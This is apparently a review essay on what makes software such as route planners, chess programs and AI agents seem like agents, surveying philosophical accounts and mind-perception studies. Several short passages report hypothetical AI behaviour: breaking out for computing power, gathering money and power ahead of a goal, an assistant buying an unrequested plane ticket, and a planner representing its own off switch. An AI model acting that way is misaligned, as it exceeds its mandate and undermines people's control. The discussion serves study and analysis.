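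### Something at stake

The table leaves out the fact that a dog can starve, which Barandiaran and colleagues consider almost central to agency. They reviewed definitions of agency from robotics, AI and biology and found a common core, in which a system does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They turned this into three conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for agency in its simplest form.

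Individuality means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings without an observer having to define the boundary. A bacterium does this by continually producing its own parts, including the membrane that encloses them. A desk with a lamp and a computer on it is a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what happens to it. Energy is a poor guide to this, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either, because a diver and a person falling off a cliff are physically almost alike once they are in the air. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore describe the asymmetry in terms of control over conditions. Let *S* be the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. Each affects how the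 other changes:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Here *Q* stands for the conditions under which they interact, such as whether there is ground underfoot. So far neither side is special. An agent can also, at certain times, change some condition *p* that belongs to *Q*:

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*)

*T* is the stretch of time in which it does so. The diver's muscles change *p* at the edge of the cliff by replacing solid ground with free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the person building the model often decides which quantities count as conditions and which as ordinary variables.

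Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. For a bacterium, sugar is good and poison is bad because of what each does to the processes that keep it alive. A planet's motion is not normative in this sense, because the planet cannot fail to follow its orbit.

They use borderline cases to show that all three conditions are needed. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors follow no norm of the person's own, so they are not actions. A kitten being warmed by its mother gets what it needs, but the mother is doing the warming, so the kitten is not acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

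The route planner meets these conditions poorly. Engineers keep it running and decide where it begins and ends, and it may run on many computers at once. It has some claim to asymmetry, because it can suggest a new route halfway through a drive without anyone asking. It most clearly fails the norm condition, because a bad route makes the driver late but does not harm the planner. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if all it does is optimise a function that someone else has fixed, which is a fair description of both route planners and chess programs.

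Their argument for individuality also challenges the view that agency depends on the observer. If a system is a distinct thing only because an observer treats it as one, something has to make the observer a distinct thing too. A second observer could do this, but would need a third. Living things stop the regress because they draw their own boundaries. Dennett could reply that the pattern in an agent's behaviour is there whether or not anyone notices it, so no chain of observers is needed.

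On this account, being alive is enough to make something an agent, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not require it. A network of habits could also qualify if each habit helped sustain the others and the network regulated its surroundings to keep itself going. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger comes a little closer to agency in this sense than a route planner does, though it does not make or repair any of its parts.

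Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the conditions to ChatGPT. They found that it fails the individuality condition because people maintain it, and the normativity condition because its developers choose the function that its training minimises. They granted that it partly meets the asymmetry condition because it feeds each word it produces back into its own input, and that it does so more fully when software lets it issue instructions to itself. They also argued that such models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them. That is no longer accurate, since models now correct errors while working through long software tasks, but the argument about who sets the standard doesn't depend on it.

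The result depends on how one reads the condition about norms. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, borrow the condition from *Defining Agency* but take it to mean only that specific goals guide the system's behaviour. They combine it with interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and conclude that systems built on large language models meet all four conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI, even though users set the initial goals. The route planner would also meet the condition about norms on this reading, because the norm need not come from the system itself, so the condition no longer separates narrow planners from agents.

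Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, keep this requirement and divide the systems that fail it into two classes. "Agential" systems meet it because they produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably only organisms do. "Agentic" systems, such as AI agents, don't meet it but give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. "Non-agentic" systems are tools that give no such impression. This scheme puts the route planner and the AI agent in different classes, as most people would. However, it separates those classes by the impression itself and doesn't explain what creates that impression.

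One finding supports the biological account as an explanation of why something appears to be an agent. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, an ant scored above all 14 AI systems for perceived agency, as expected if people were responding to whether something has a life to lose. But an ant also differs from AlphaZero in having a body and in doing many different things, and the survey cannot show which of these differences affected the ratings. The account also does not explain why Cicero scored highest among the AI systems, since it has no more at stake than any other program.

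### Goals inside the system

*Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, June 2026) also argues that goals must come from within, but without appealing to biology. It examines AI agents along five dimensions: goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. In a typical AI agent, much of this lies outside the language model. The surrounding software, or "scaffolding", may keep the written goal in a file, store notes on progress and decide when to call the model again. Xing and colleagues call such systems "agentic" and reserve "agentive" for systems whose abilities arise from their own internal organisation. In their view, only agentive systems have genuine agency. They also want learning to come from within, and describe it as "continuous and endogenous" in a passage quoted by Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology. Such a system would keep updating itself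 from what happens in use and from experiences it simulates with its own world model.

The proposal matches a common suspicion about AI agents, that what looks like initiative is the work of the engineers who wrote the workflow. It also matters in practice because a system that depends on a prescribed workflow may fail when a task departs from it.

Where a goal is stored seems a poor test of agency, though. A person with severe memory loss who keeps their plans in a notebook is still an agent. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of a company, whose legal form gives it a goal and whose board of directors does its planning. Many people are willing to call a company an agent, even though nearly all of its organisation is scaffolding.

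Building a goal into a planner also does little to make it seem like an agent. Suppose a program can only direct ambulances to the nearest hospital. Its goal is permanently built in, so no user gives it a destination. It still seems no more like an agent than an ordinary route planner, and if anything less. Xing and colleagues could answer that this program has no identity and doesn't regulate itself or learn. But then those other dimensions would explain most of the difference between planners and agents, and of these, only learning has a detailed argument behind it.

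### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some existing programs are agents in a minimal sense, even though people built them and chose what they would learn. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour controlled by thought. In Butlin's example, a bird enters a certain visual state when red pellets are in front of it. It pecks at some, finds them good to eat, and, because the state goes along with red pellets, learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The state has become something like a belief that red pellets are there, and pecking has become an action. Thermostats and plants also respond selectively to their surroundings, but they did not learn those responses.

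Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions count too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned to produce the label "panda" when in an internal state that goes along with pictures of pandas. It meets these conditions but doesn't seem like an agent. Butlin suggests that this is because of how it learned. In supervised learning, the program produces an answer, receives the correct one and adjusts itself to come closer next time. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

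In reinforcement learning, the program receives a reward and never learns what the right action would have been. Its action also affects the situation it faces next, so an action that earns nothing now may be worth taking for what it makes possible. One common method keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

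*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a program can take 2 points immediately and end the game, or make a move that earns nothing but leads to a position where it can win 10. Its estimates all start at 0. After enough wins, its estimate for the winning move approaches 10. With γ at 0.9, the next time it makes the preparatory move the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Its estimate for that move climbs towards 9, and it starts choosing the move over the 2 points because of the position the move leads to.

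Butlin's criterion for agency is instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how those outputs contribute to later success. Programs that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to look ahead also qualify, which would include MuZero. A program remains an agent after training stops, because past learning still explains what it does.

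This conflicts directly with the biological account, since engineers choose the reward. Butlin sets that account aside as too closely tied to biology and explains the origin of norms differently. Natural selection gives a heart the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood persisted. Learning similarly preserves whatever had the right effects. A heart has a function but no goals, whereas reinforcement learning, Butlin argues, produces goals that belong to the whole system, because they explain sequences of its behaviour over time. If evolution can give an animal goals it never chose, it is not obvious why an engineer's choice of reward should disqualify a machine.

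Butlin's account implies that the route planner is not an agent. Planning with a model that a programmer has supplied is not enough for agency, because it involves no learning, and Butlin adds that such planners have little autonomy. The route planner receives its map ready-made. The network that estimates its travel times does learn, but it learns as AlexNet does, by comparing its predictions with the right answers.

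On this account, the ingredient is a history of how the system came to behave as it does, and this has odd results. The chess computer that Dennett described in 1971 would not be an agent, because people wrote its program, but AlphaZero would be, because it learned by playing against itself. A program could also be trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does, and Butlin accepts that the copy would not be an agent, although the two behave identically. Butlin also accepts, though many people will find it hard to believe, that an exact replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first, because it had never learned anything.

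People using software also can't see whether it learned to do what it does. Engineers could train a route planner by having it choose one turn at a time and rewarding it for quick journeys, until it recommended the same routes as the present software. By Butlin's test, only the new planner would be an agent, though drivers couldn't tell the two apart.

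## The view that narrow planners only lack scope

A route planner finds a way around a closed road but never suggests catching a later train. Drivers can see this narrowness, though not how engineers trained the planner. On the scope view, only this narrowness keeps the planner from seeming like an agent, and the same search would seem like one if it had more of the world to model and act on.

### The same search with more to search through

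Suppose a driver leaves home at 8:40 to catch a 9:00 train to a meeting in another city. Because of roadworks, the quickest road to the station takes 22 minutes. An ordinary planner recommends that road, and the driver misses the train by two minutes.

A wider planner could also represent the train timetable, the meeting and the driver's phone. Suppose it estimates the total minutes lost under each plan. Taking the 9:30 train and arriving late loses 80, turning back and joining by video loses 70, and taking the 9:30 train after asking the organiser to start half an hour later loses 55. It picks the plan with the smallest total, just as it does with roads, and sends the organiser a message. The organiser might well assume that an assistant had thought about the problem.

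The same search becomes much harder when its scope widens. A route planner can cover a continent because it keeps only the quickest route to each junction, and the number of junctions is manageable. In the wider world, each "junction" is a complete situation, including where the driver is, whether the organiser has replied and whether the phone is charged. Just 40 yes-or-no facts combine into 2<sup>40</sup> situations, more than a trillion. The program would have to learn which facts to ignore and which plans are worth exploring. MuZero already learns a simplified model and explores only promising moves, yet it is still a narrow planner, which counts against the view that this ability is the special ingredient agents need.

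Google has slightly widened the scope of its route planner. An Associated Press report from November 2025, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini AI To Transform Google Maps Into a More Conversational Experience*, describes a redesign meant to make the app more like "an insightful passenger" who gives directions and also recommends places to eat, shop or sightsee. People seldom compare an ordinary route planner to a passenger. However, the redesigned app also holds conversations, which may explain the comparison better than its wider scope does, and a reporter's phrase about a new product is weak evidence either way.

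### A thermostat on a website

A comment on Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of a report by the researcher Eric Drexler, also helps clarify what "scope" means by comparing Google Maps with a thermostat. The commenter points out that people think of Google Maps as a tool even though it plans around obstacles that are "within the ontology of its map", meaning among the kinds of thing it can represent. A thermostat is much simpler, but it senses the temperature of an actual room and controls the heater.

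The commenter then imagines a website called "Google Thermostat Maps". An ordinary thermostat might turn the heater on when the room is below 19 degrees. With the website, a person reads a thermometer, types in 18, sees "heater on" and turns the heater on by hand. The calculation is the same, but the website seems no more like an agent than a printed table would.

The intentional stance helps explain the difference. If we suppose the thermostat "wants" the room to be at least 19 degrees, we can predict what will happen to the room when somebody opens a window. If we suppose the same about the website, we can predict only which words will appear on a screen, because whether the room warms up depends on the person reading them.

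The comparison slightly understates what Google Maps does on its own. It receives live traffic data and the phone's location directly, and it reroutes drivers without being asked. It needs somebody else only to act on its output. Connecting that output to a steering wheel and pedals would be the website experiment in reverse, and would produce part of a driverless car, which Chai and Railton rate well above an image classifier in agency. But this experiment is less clean, because a driverless car also has to recognise pedestrians and react to other cars, so its domain grows along with its control.

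Breadth of domain and direct connection to the world are therefore different things, and a system can have either without the other:

| | Somebody else carries out the action | The system acts directly |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow domain | Route planner, thermostat website | Thermostat, robot vacuum cleaner |
| Broad domain | Chatbot that only answers questions | AI agent, dog, person |

The website experiment changes only the connection, so it cannot show how much breadth matters. Connection alone does little to make a system appear to be an agent, since people disagree about whether a thermostat is one even when it controls a heater. Connection is also not always necessary. A doctor who gives advice over the phone leaves the patient to take the medicine, and nobody thinks the doctor is less of an agent. This may be because the doctor can ask new questions, change the advice or call an ambulance,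 or because everyone knows that doctors are people.

Developers can also change the connection without changing the breadth. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an AI agent's autonomy as how far its developers design it to act without the user's involvement. They argue that developers can choose this level for a given set of capabilities and environment, and describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For example, an AI agent that books flights could wait for its user to approve each purchase, or make the purchases while the user watches. It knows the same things and has the same goal in both cases, but the version that buys tickets by itself would probably seem more like an agent. So if narrow planners lack only scope, "scope" has to include what they can affect as well as what they can represent.

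### Dennett's enriched thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett widens a thermostat in both ways at once. He first grants it a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, then takes most of this back because the thermostat has no concept of a room or a boiler. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes some A is too F and that doing K would change this.

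Dennett then gives the device more ways to learn about the temperature. It gets an eye that can spot people huddled and shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also gives it more to do. It chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the seals around the doors and windows.

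Each addition makes it harder to move the device to a water tank, where shivering people and fuel prices would be irrelevant. Eventually the device could, in practice, work in only one kind of world. Dennett thinks that at that point we say it has beliefs about heat and about that very room. He sees no magic moment in the transition from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it.

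The route planner resembles Dennett's thermostat before he enriched it. Its search would work just as well if the arrows on its map stood for cables in a computer network and the travel times for delays. A map of a continent's roads is too detailed to match any real computer network, but its numbers still don't determine that the arrows represent roads. Adding train times, fuel prices and drivers' complaints would begin to determine what the arrows represent, because those make sense only in a world where people make journeys.

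Dennett was asking which things have beliefs and what their beliefs are about. His argument supports the scope view only if systems seem more like agents when their internal states are tied more closely to a particular world. This is plausible for the thermostat website, where a user could type in the water level of a tank instead of a temperature and get an equally useful answer. But Dennett also notes that a general-purpose eye, unlike a shivering detector, would make the inside of the device vastly more complicated. The enriched thermostat therefore differs from the simple one in much more than scope, and someone who believes in a special ingredient could look for it in the added machinery.

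### Agenticness as a matter of degree

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in 2023 by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, makes scope a major part of its definition of "agenticness". The paper defines the term as how well a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments while adapting and needing little direct supervision, and divides it into four components.

Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system can pursue. Environmental complexity depends on factors such as how many domains, people and tools are involved and how long the task lasts. A program that plays every board game expertly has more environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system handles the unexpected. Human customer-service staff are more adaptable than a system with fixed rules.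 Independent execution is how reliably the system can achieve its goal with little human intervention or supervision. Some cars can drive this way in certain conditions.

Goal complexity and environmental complexity are mostly about breadth, while independent execution is similar to direct connection. By this definition, a route planner is slightly agentic and would become more so as its scope grew. Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time.

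In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues give Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example from "earlier generations of agentic AI systems". This is surprising because they generally reserve "agentic" for systems with a high degree of agenticness. Deep Blue's goal was hard for a person to achieve, but it could pursue only that goal, and IBM's engineers moved the pieces for it. Perhaps great skill in one domain can make up for narrowness, or perhaps they use the word loosely in the footnote. They also write that agenticness is conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with their example about board games.

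Another of their examples suggests why breadth might affect how people see a system. A user asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A route planner can't make a mistake like this, because the worst it can do is recommend a bad road. When a system could have done many things, its mistake looks more like a decision, and people want to know why it did that instead of something else.

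### Broad knowledge in a tool

Wide knowledge does not always make a system seem like an agent. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes AI "services", which perform tasks by delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translation program would be a service, even though it would need detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science. Its model of the world might be wider than any person's, but it would still only translate text.

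Drexler also argues that optimising a system for a narrow task pushes it away from long-term planning, because planning for anything else rarely helps with the task. Shah compares this to vehicle design, where optimising a racecar for speed and a bus for carrying passengers doesn't produce a vehicle that is good at everything.

In the comments, John_Maxwell suggests that generality and goal-directedness are probably independent. Classification programs have become better and arguably more general without considering strategies such as taking over other computers to speed up their own improvement. Another commenter, ESRogs, thinks AlphaZero could become far better at Go without deciding to break out into the physical world to get more computing power.

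A defender of the scope view can reply that the translation program has only one kind of action and finishes when the text ends, so its scope is wide only in what it represents. A collection of tools is harder for the scope view to explain. Peter McCluskey, who doubts that ordinary AI services could easily form a dangerous agent, imagines combining a driverless car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover. Together they cover many domains, but they still seem like four tools. To seem like an agent, a system may need a single search that can compare actions in different domains, as the wider planner compared a later train with a video call.

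Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that this would be hard to build. Someone could connect a program that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the combined system internet access so that it could use other services. Shah replies that it would be odd to say such a system aims at a long-term goal, since its behavior depends on what somebody asks the planner to do. Developers now build AI systems in roughly this way, and people call them agents even though the goals usually come from users.

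### From a wide world model to a self-model

A self-model is not a separate ingredient if wide scope brings one with it. To predict its surroundings accurately, a system has to represent whatever strongly affects them. If the system acts on its surroundings, that includes its own actions and their effects, and predicting its later actions requires some representation of the system that will choose them. This is why the planner that advises 10,000 drivers has to account for its own advice. A planner whose domain included electricity supplies might also have to represent the machines it runs on.

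Ngo's example of an AI with an advanced model of physics or language that leaves out the AI itself counts against this argument. Ngo points out that people learn about the world from a first-person perspective, whereas such an AI might train on abstract third-person data. When a language model learns from a fixed collection of text, its guess about the next word does not change what that word is, so ignoring its own outputs does not make its predictions worse during that training.

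Both arguments can be partly right, as a town map on a wall illustrates. A map of the whole town has to show the building where it hangs, but it doesn't need an arrow that says "You are here". Likewise, a wide enough world model will contain facts about AI companies and their data centres, perhaps even about a program with a particular name, without identifying that program as the one the model belongs to. The arrow becomes useful when somebody wants to walk somewhere. Similarly, a system that acts needs some way to tell which events in its model it can control. The argument from scope to a self-model is therefore much more convincing for a system that acts on a wide world than for one that only represents it.

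Even then, the self-model may contain very little. The planner with 10,000 drivers can represent its influence as a single number, the share of drivers it sends south. It needs to represent itself as a machine with an off switch only if somebody might switch it off and being switched off would affect its plans.

### Planning to plan better

A planner that can improve its own planning has another reason to represent itself. Ramana Kumar and Daniel Kokotajlo call this self-improvement "P₂B", short for "plan to P₂B better". The definition is deliberately circular, because a system that plans better can also make better plans for improving its planning.

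Whether such improvement is worthwhile depends partly on the time span. Suppose a system has similar tasks that take 60 minutes each, and it could first spend 90 minutes building a tool that cuts each task to 40 minutes. With four tasks, building the tool wastes 10 minutes, since the total is 250 minutes (90 + 4 × 40) instead of 240. With ten tasks, it saves 110 minutes, since the total is 490 minutes (90 + 10 × 40) instead of 600. A system that plans only one task ahead will never build the tool. To recognize that the tool is worth building, a system has to look further ahead and represent its own speed as something it can change.

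Kokotajlo (2022), in *Why agents are powerful*, treats agents as successful feedback loops. A planning algorithm chooses actions that bring in more data for a learning algorithm and more resources for planning, both of which lead to better plans. Kokotajlo compares the loop to a fire, whose heat ignites the fuel that keeps it burning. Simpler systems form weaker loops, and Kokotajlo ranks systems in levels, with learners at level 2, imitators at level 3 and planners at level 4. An imitator can behave much like a planner by copying the success of others, but it tends to do worse where there are no good examples to copy.

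Kokotajlo claims that developers will eventually get agents if they keep demanding faster learning and higher scores across a larger and more diverse range of environments. On this account, they can build powerful systems that are not agents only by doing something clever and costly. The account differs from the usual scope view because it has wider scope leading to agency partly by changing how the system works. The system gains a feedback loop, which is a new mechanism even if developers didn't intend it.

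The account also makes it less important whether a system has goals of its own. Kokotajlo compares an agent to a car, which can carry almost any passenger and for which the passenger is dead weight during most of the journey. An agent with a difficult goal similarly spends most of its time gathering knowledge, money and power, which would help with almost any goal, and turns to its own goal near the end. Its behavior until then depends little on who supplied the goal.

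The route planner is part of a loop of this kind but doesn't direct it. Drivers who use it can supply data that improve its later forecasts, but it never recommends a road in order to find out how busy that road is. The company that runs the planner is a better candidate for an agent in Kokotajlo's sense, since it can use the planner to attract users and spend what it earns on improving it.

Kokotajlo's claim seems to conflict with Drexler's argument that optimisation for a task keeps a system focused on it. Each could be right about a different kind of training. Gathering resources doesn't help a program translate a page, but it might help a system that has to succeed at many unfamiliar tasks over a long period. Kokotajlo calls the theory "a beta version at best" and admits that no proof or decisive empirical study supports it.

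### Profiles instead of a single scale

Some accounts reject the choice between a missing ingredient and missing scope. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives each system a profile with five dimensions. One system can score higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others, so there may be no answer to which is more of an agent.

The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system has a minimal degree of it if attributing goals to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. A higher degree requires the system to represent what its possible actions would lead to and how valuable those outcomes are, and to choose accordingly. A system that has only learned which actions tend to have good results does not meet this higher standard. Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all.

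Autonomy means starting to act without prompting and, at a higher level, relying more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy means affecting the world without help. Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Dung, like Butlin, counts this as planning only if the system has learned that some outcomes are useful as steps towards others. Intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung holds that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

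The table below applies these definitions to a route planner, a chess program that taught itself by playing, and a current AI agent. The scores are rough, although Dung discusses game-playing programs and chatbots without tools.

| Dimension | Route planner | Chess program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Compares outcomes, but only of journeys | Compares outcomes, but only in chess | Pursues many kinds of goal |
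| Autonomy | Low: reroutes unprompted after receiving a destination | Some: learned how to play, but develops no new goals | Some: needs a task, then chooses many of the steps |
| Efficacy | None: the driver carries out the plan | Low: acts on a virtual board | Moderate or high: can run programs, send messages and buy things |
| Planning | None by Dung's rule, because programmers supplied the method | Strong, but only within a game | Strong across many kinds of task |
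| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed: can state and revise reasons |

The profile explains the difference between a chatbot and an AI agent well. Dung writes that an unaided language model lacks even minimal efficacy because it only produces text, and that ChatGPT does nothing until prompted. If developers give the same model tools and let it keep working without new prompts, its efficacy and autonomy rise, even though it has no more information about the world than before.

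Low efficacy alone cannot explain why the route planner seems like a tool. Dung notes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on every other dimension and are still agents. The route planner scores low on autonomy, planning and intentionality as well as efficacy.

Under Dung's rule, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By the scores above, the AI agent has more agency than the chess program. It does not clearly have more agency than a dog, which probably plans less far ahead but starts its own activities and moves around without anyone's help.

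The scheme's highest level of efficacy requires acting on the physical world, which is questionable because it could put a robot that moves boxes above an AI agent that manages a company's money. Shavit and colleagues do not tie agenticness to physical action, and they consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots. Their view seems to better reflect how much such systems can do.

None of the five dimensions is breadth, which is the more serious problem for someone who thinks that scope is what matters. Breadth enters indirectly, because Dung says that a goal-directed system aims for the same states in many kinds of situation and that long-term planning tends to go with general intelligence. But a program that plays only chess could receive the same profile as one that plays every board game, although Shavit and colleagues would rate the broader program higher.

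Dung also sets aside research on when people attribute agency to machines, because superficial features such as physical appearance influence those judgements. The profile therefore describes what a system can do, but people may judge whether it seems like an agent by something else.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) goes further and treats agency as independent of intelligence. It profiles a system's agency along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it can proceed without human oversight, and goal persistence is whether it finds another way when its first approach fails.

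They propose a slider for each dimension. At each layer of a language model, the internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers would train a simple classifier to find the direction, *v*, in which these numbers shift when the model is, for example, more persistent. They could then push the state in that direction while the model is running:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

A positive α should make the model more persistent and a negative α less so, without taking away its knowledge or tools. If people then saw the less persistent version as less of an agent, scope could not be the whole explanation. Boddy and Joseph have described how the sliders would work but have not yet tested them.

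## How perceived agency is measured in people

Boddy and Joseph's sliders would give researchers several versions of one model, with the same knowledge but different degrees of persistence. Researchers would also need to measure how much each version seems like an agent to people. Most studies use questionnaires, but a few use reactions that people don't deliberately control, such as how much time they think passed between an action and its effect.

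Researchers have not agreed on what to ask people when measuring perceived agency. Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, found the terms "social agency" or "social agent" in at least 45 papers from one robotics conference between 2011 and 2020, often without a definition. Two studies can both report that a robot seemed to have agency even though their participants answered quite different questions.

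### Agency and experience

Much of this research builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an online study of how people perceive 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a seven-week-old fetus and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot built for social interaction. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities. For planning, for example, they judged which character was more capable of making plans and working towards a goal, using a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

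Gray and colleagues then used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain why some ratings rise and fall together. If the characters that rank high for hunger also rank high for fear, for example, one dimension can represent both. They found two dimensions, which together explained 97 per cent of the variation. Experience covers 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Agency covers the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to something, is often divided into these two dimensions.

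The capacities do not divide cleanly between agency and experience. A capacity's "loading" measures how closely it follows a dimension, with a maximum of 1. In Gray and colleagues' supplement, self-control loads 0.97 on agency and 0.18 on experience. Planning loads 0.82 on agency and 0.55 on experience, while thought loads 0.73 and 0.68, so thought fits experience almost as well as agency. Before the analysis fully separated the two dimensions, the larger factor accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and the smaller for 8. Characters that ranked high on one capacity therefore tended to rank high on most of the others.

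The exceptions make the second dimension useful. Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), a summary of the study, reports that respondents saw the infant as high in experience and low in agency, and God as the reverse. They rated ordinary adults highest on both and rated the dead woman as having neither. Kismet's position was closer to God's than to the infant's. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) cites the study for the general finding that people see robots as low in experience and moderate in agency. *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, 2022) describes Kismet's agency as roughly equal to that of the five-year-old girl.

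That score is surprisingly high for a robot that communicated in "vocal babbles", but the way Kismet was described may have raised it. Respondents read that Kismet perceives people's social signals and answers them with its gaze, face and posture. This comes close to telling them that it can communicate and recognise emotions, which both count towards agency. An accurate description of a chess program wouldn't raise its score in this way, even if the program planned far better than Kismet. The scores are also relative to the other 12 characters, so they can't be compared directly with the 0–100 ratings on which AlphaZero scored below an ant.

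Gray and colleagues also asked respondents which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and which would be more painful to harm. Judgments about punishment correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, while judgments about harm correlated 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Gray and colleagues link agency to responsibility and experience to rights. The correlations are based on only 13 characters, several of them unusual, but they suggest that people could hold a machine responsible for something without worrying about hurting it.

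The characters' scores depended partly on who was judging. More religious respondents saw more agency in God and less in the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman, and Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. Gray and colleagues ran 234 comparisons between groups, and 23 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 12, so some of these differences are probably real, but it is hard to say which.

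### Three dimensions instead of two

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, each respondent judged many characters on one capacity. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that this design shows how people compare beings, not how they think mental capacities fit together. People might rank the characters similarly for joy and for pain without seeing any special connection between the two.

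They reversed the design, and in most of their studies each person rated a single character on 40 capacities. The first study, with 405 participants, used a beetle and a robot because people disagree about what either can do, and those disagreements show which capacities people group together. For example, someone who thinks a beetle can feel pain may also think it gets tired. The second study repeated the first with 406 participants. In the third, 200 people rated the beetle and the robot side by side, and in the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from an adult human to a stapler.

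All four studies produced the same three groups. "Body" includes hunger, pain and tiredness, "heart" includes pride, guilt and telling right from wrong, and "mind" includes seeing, remembering and making choices. None of these groups corresponds to agency. Working toward a goal falls under mind, self-restraint under heart, and free will, surprisingly, under body. Weisman and colleagues suspect that people took "free will" to mean being able to start moving without an outside cause.

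Weisman and colleagues found agency and experience again when they used the original method of comparing characters, even with their own 40 capacities. So the 2007 result is reliable. Comparing entities is arguably the right method for judging whether a route planner seems more like an agent than a dog does, but it is less suitable for finding out which capacities people have in mind when they make that judgement.

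*How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also found three dimensions. In the first study, 148 students each rated one of 16 agents, such as a rabbit, a large company or the most advanced robot of 2050, on 28 capacities. Even random answers produce some apparent patterns, so to decide how many dimensions to keep, Malle shuffled the data hundreds of times and kept only those that were stronger than the dimensions in the shuffled data. The remaining three were affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction. Affect is much like experience, and the other two split agency in two.

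The table compares where five capacities from the original agency dimension, or close equivalents, ended up.

| Capacity | Gray and colleagues | Weisman and colleagues | Malle's first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or working toward a goal | Agency | Mind | Moral and mental regulation |
| Telling right from wrong | Agency | Heart | Moral and mental regulation |
| Understanding others' feelings | Agency | Heart | Moral and mental regulation |
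| Remembering | Agency | Mind | Reality interaction |
| Communicating | Agency | Mind | Reality interaction |

The two schemes group planning with different capacities. Weisman's scheme groups it with remembering and communicating, which a route planner arguably does, and Malle's groups it with morality and empathy, which a route planner lacks. The wording may explain some of this difference, since a system can work toward a goal it did not choose, whereas the planning in Malle's study appeared alongside deliberating and choosing. The two halves of agency in Malle's data were also not fully separate, since they correlated at 0.42 when the analysis allowed them to overlap.

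Malle later asked some people which capacities they would want a robot to have, rather than which ones it has. Their answers were clearest when grouped into five dimensions, which separated positive from negative feelings, and moral judgement from understanding other people. Malle's final questionnaire has 20 items, four for each dimension, and researchers can combine them into three scores when they ask what a system can actually do.

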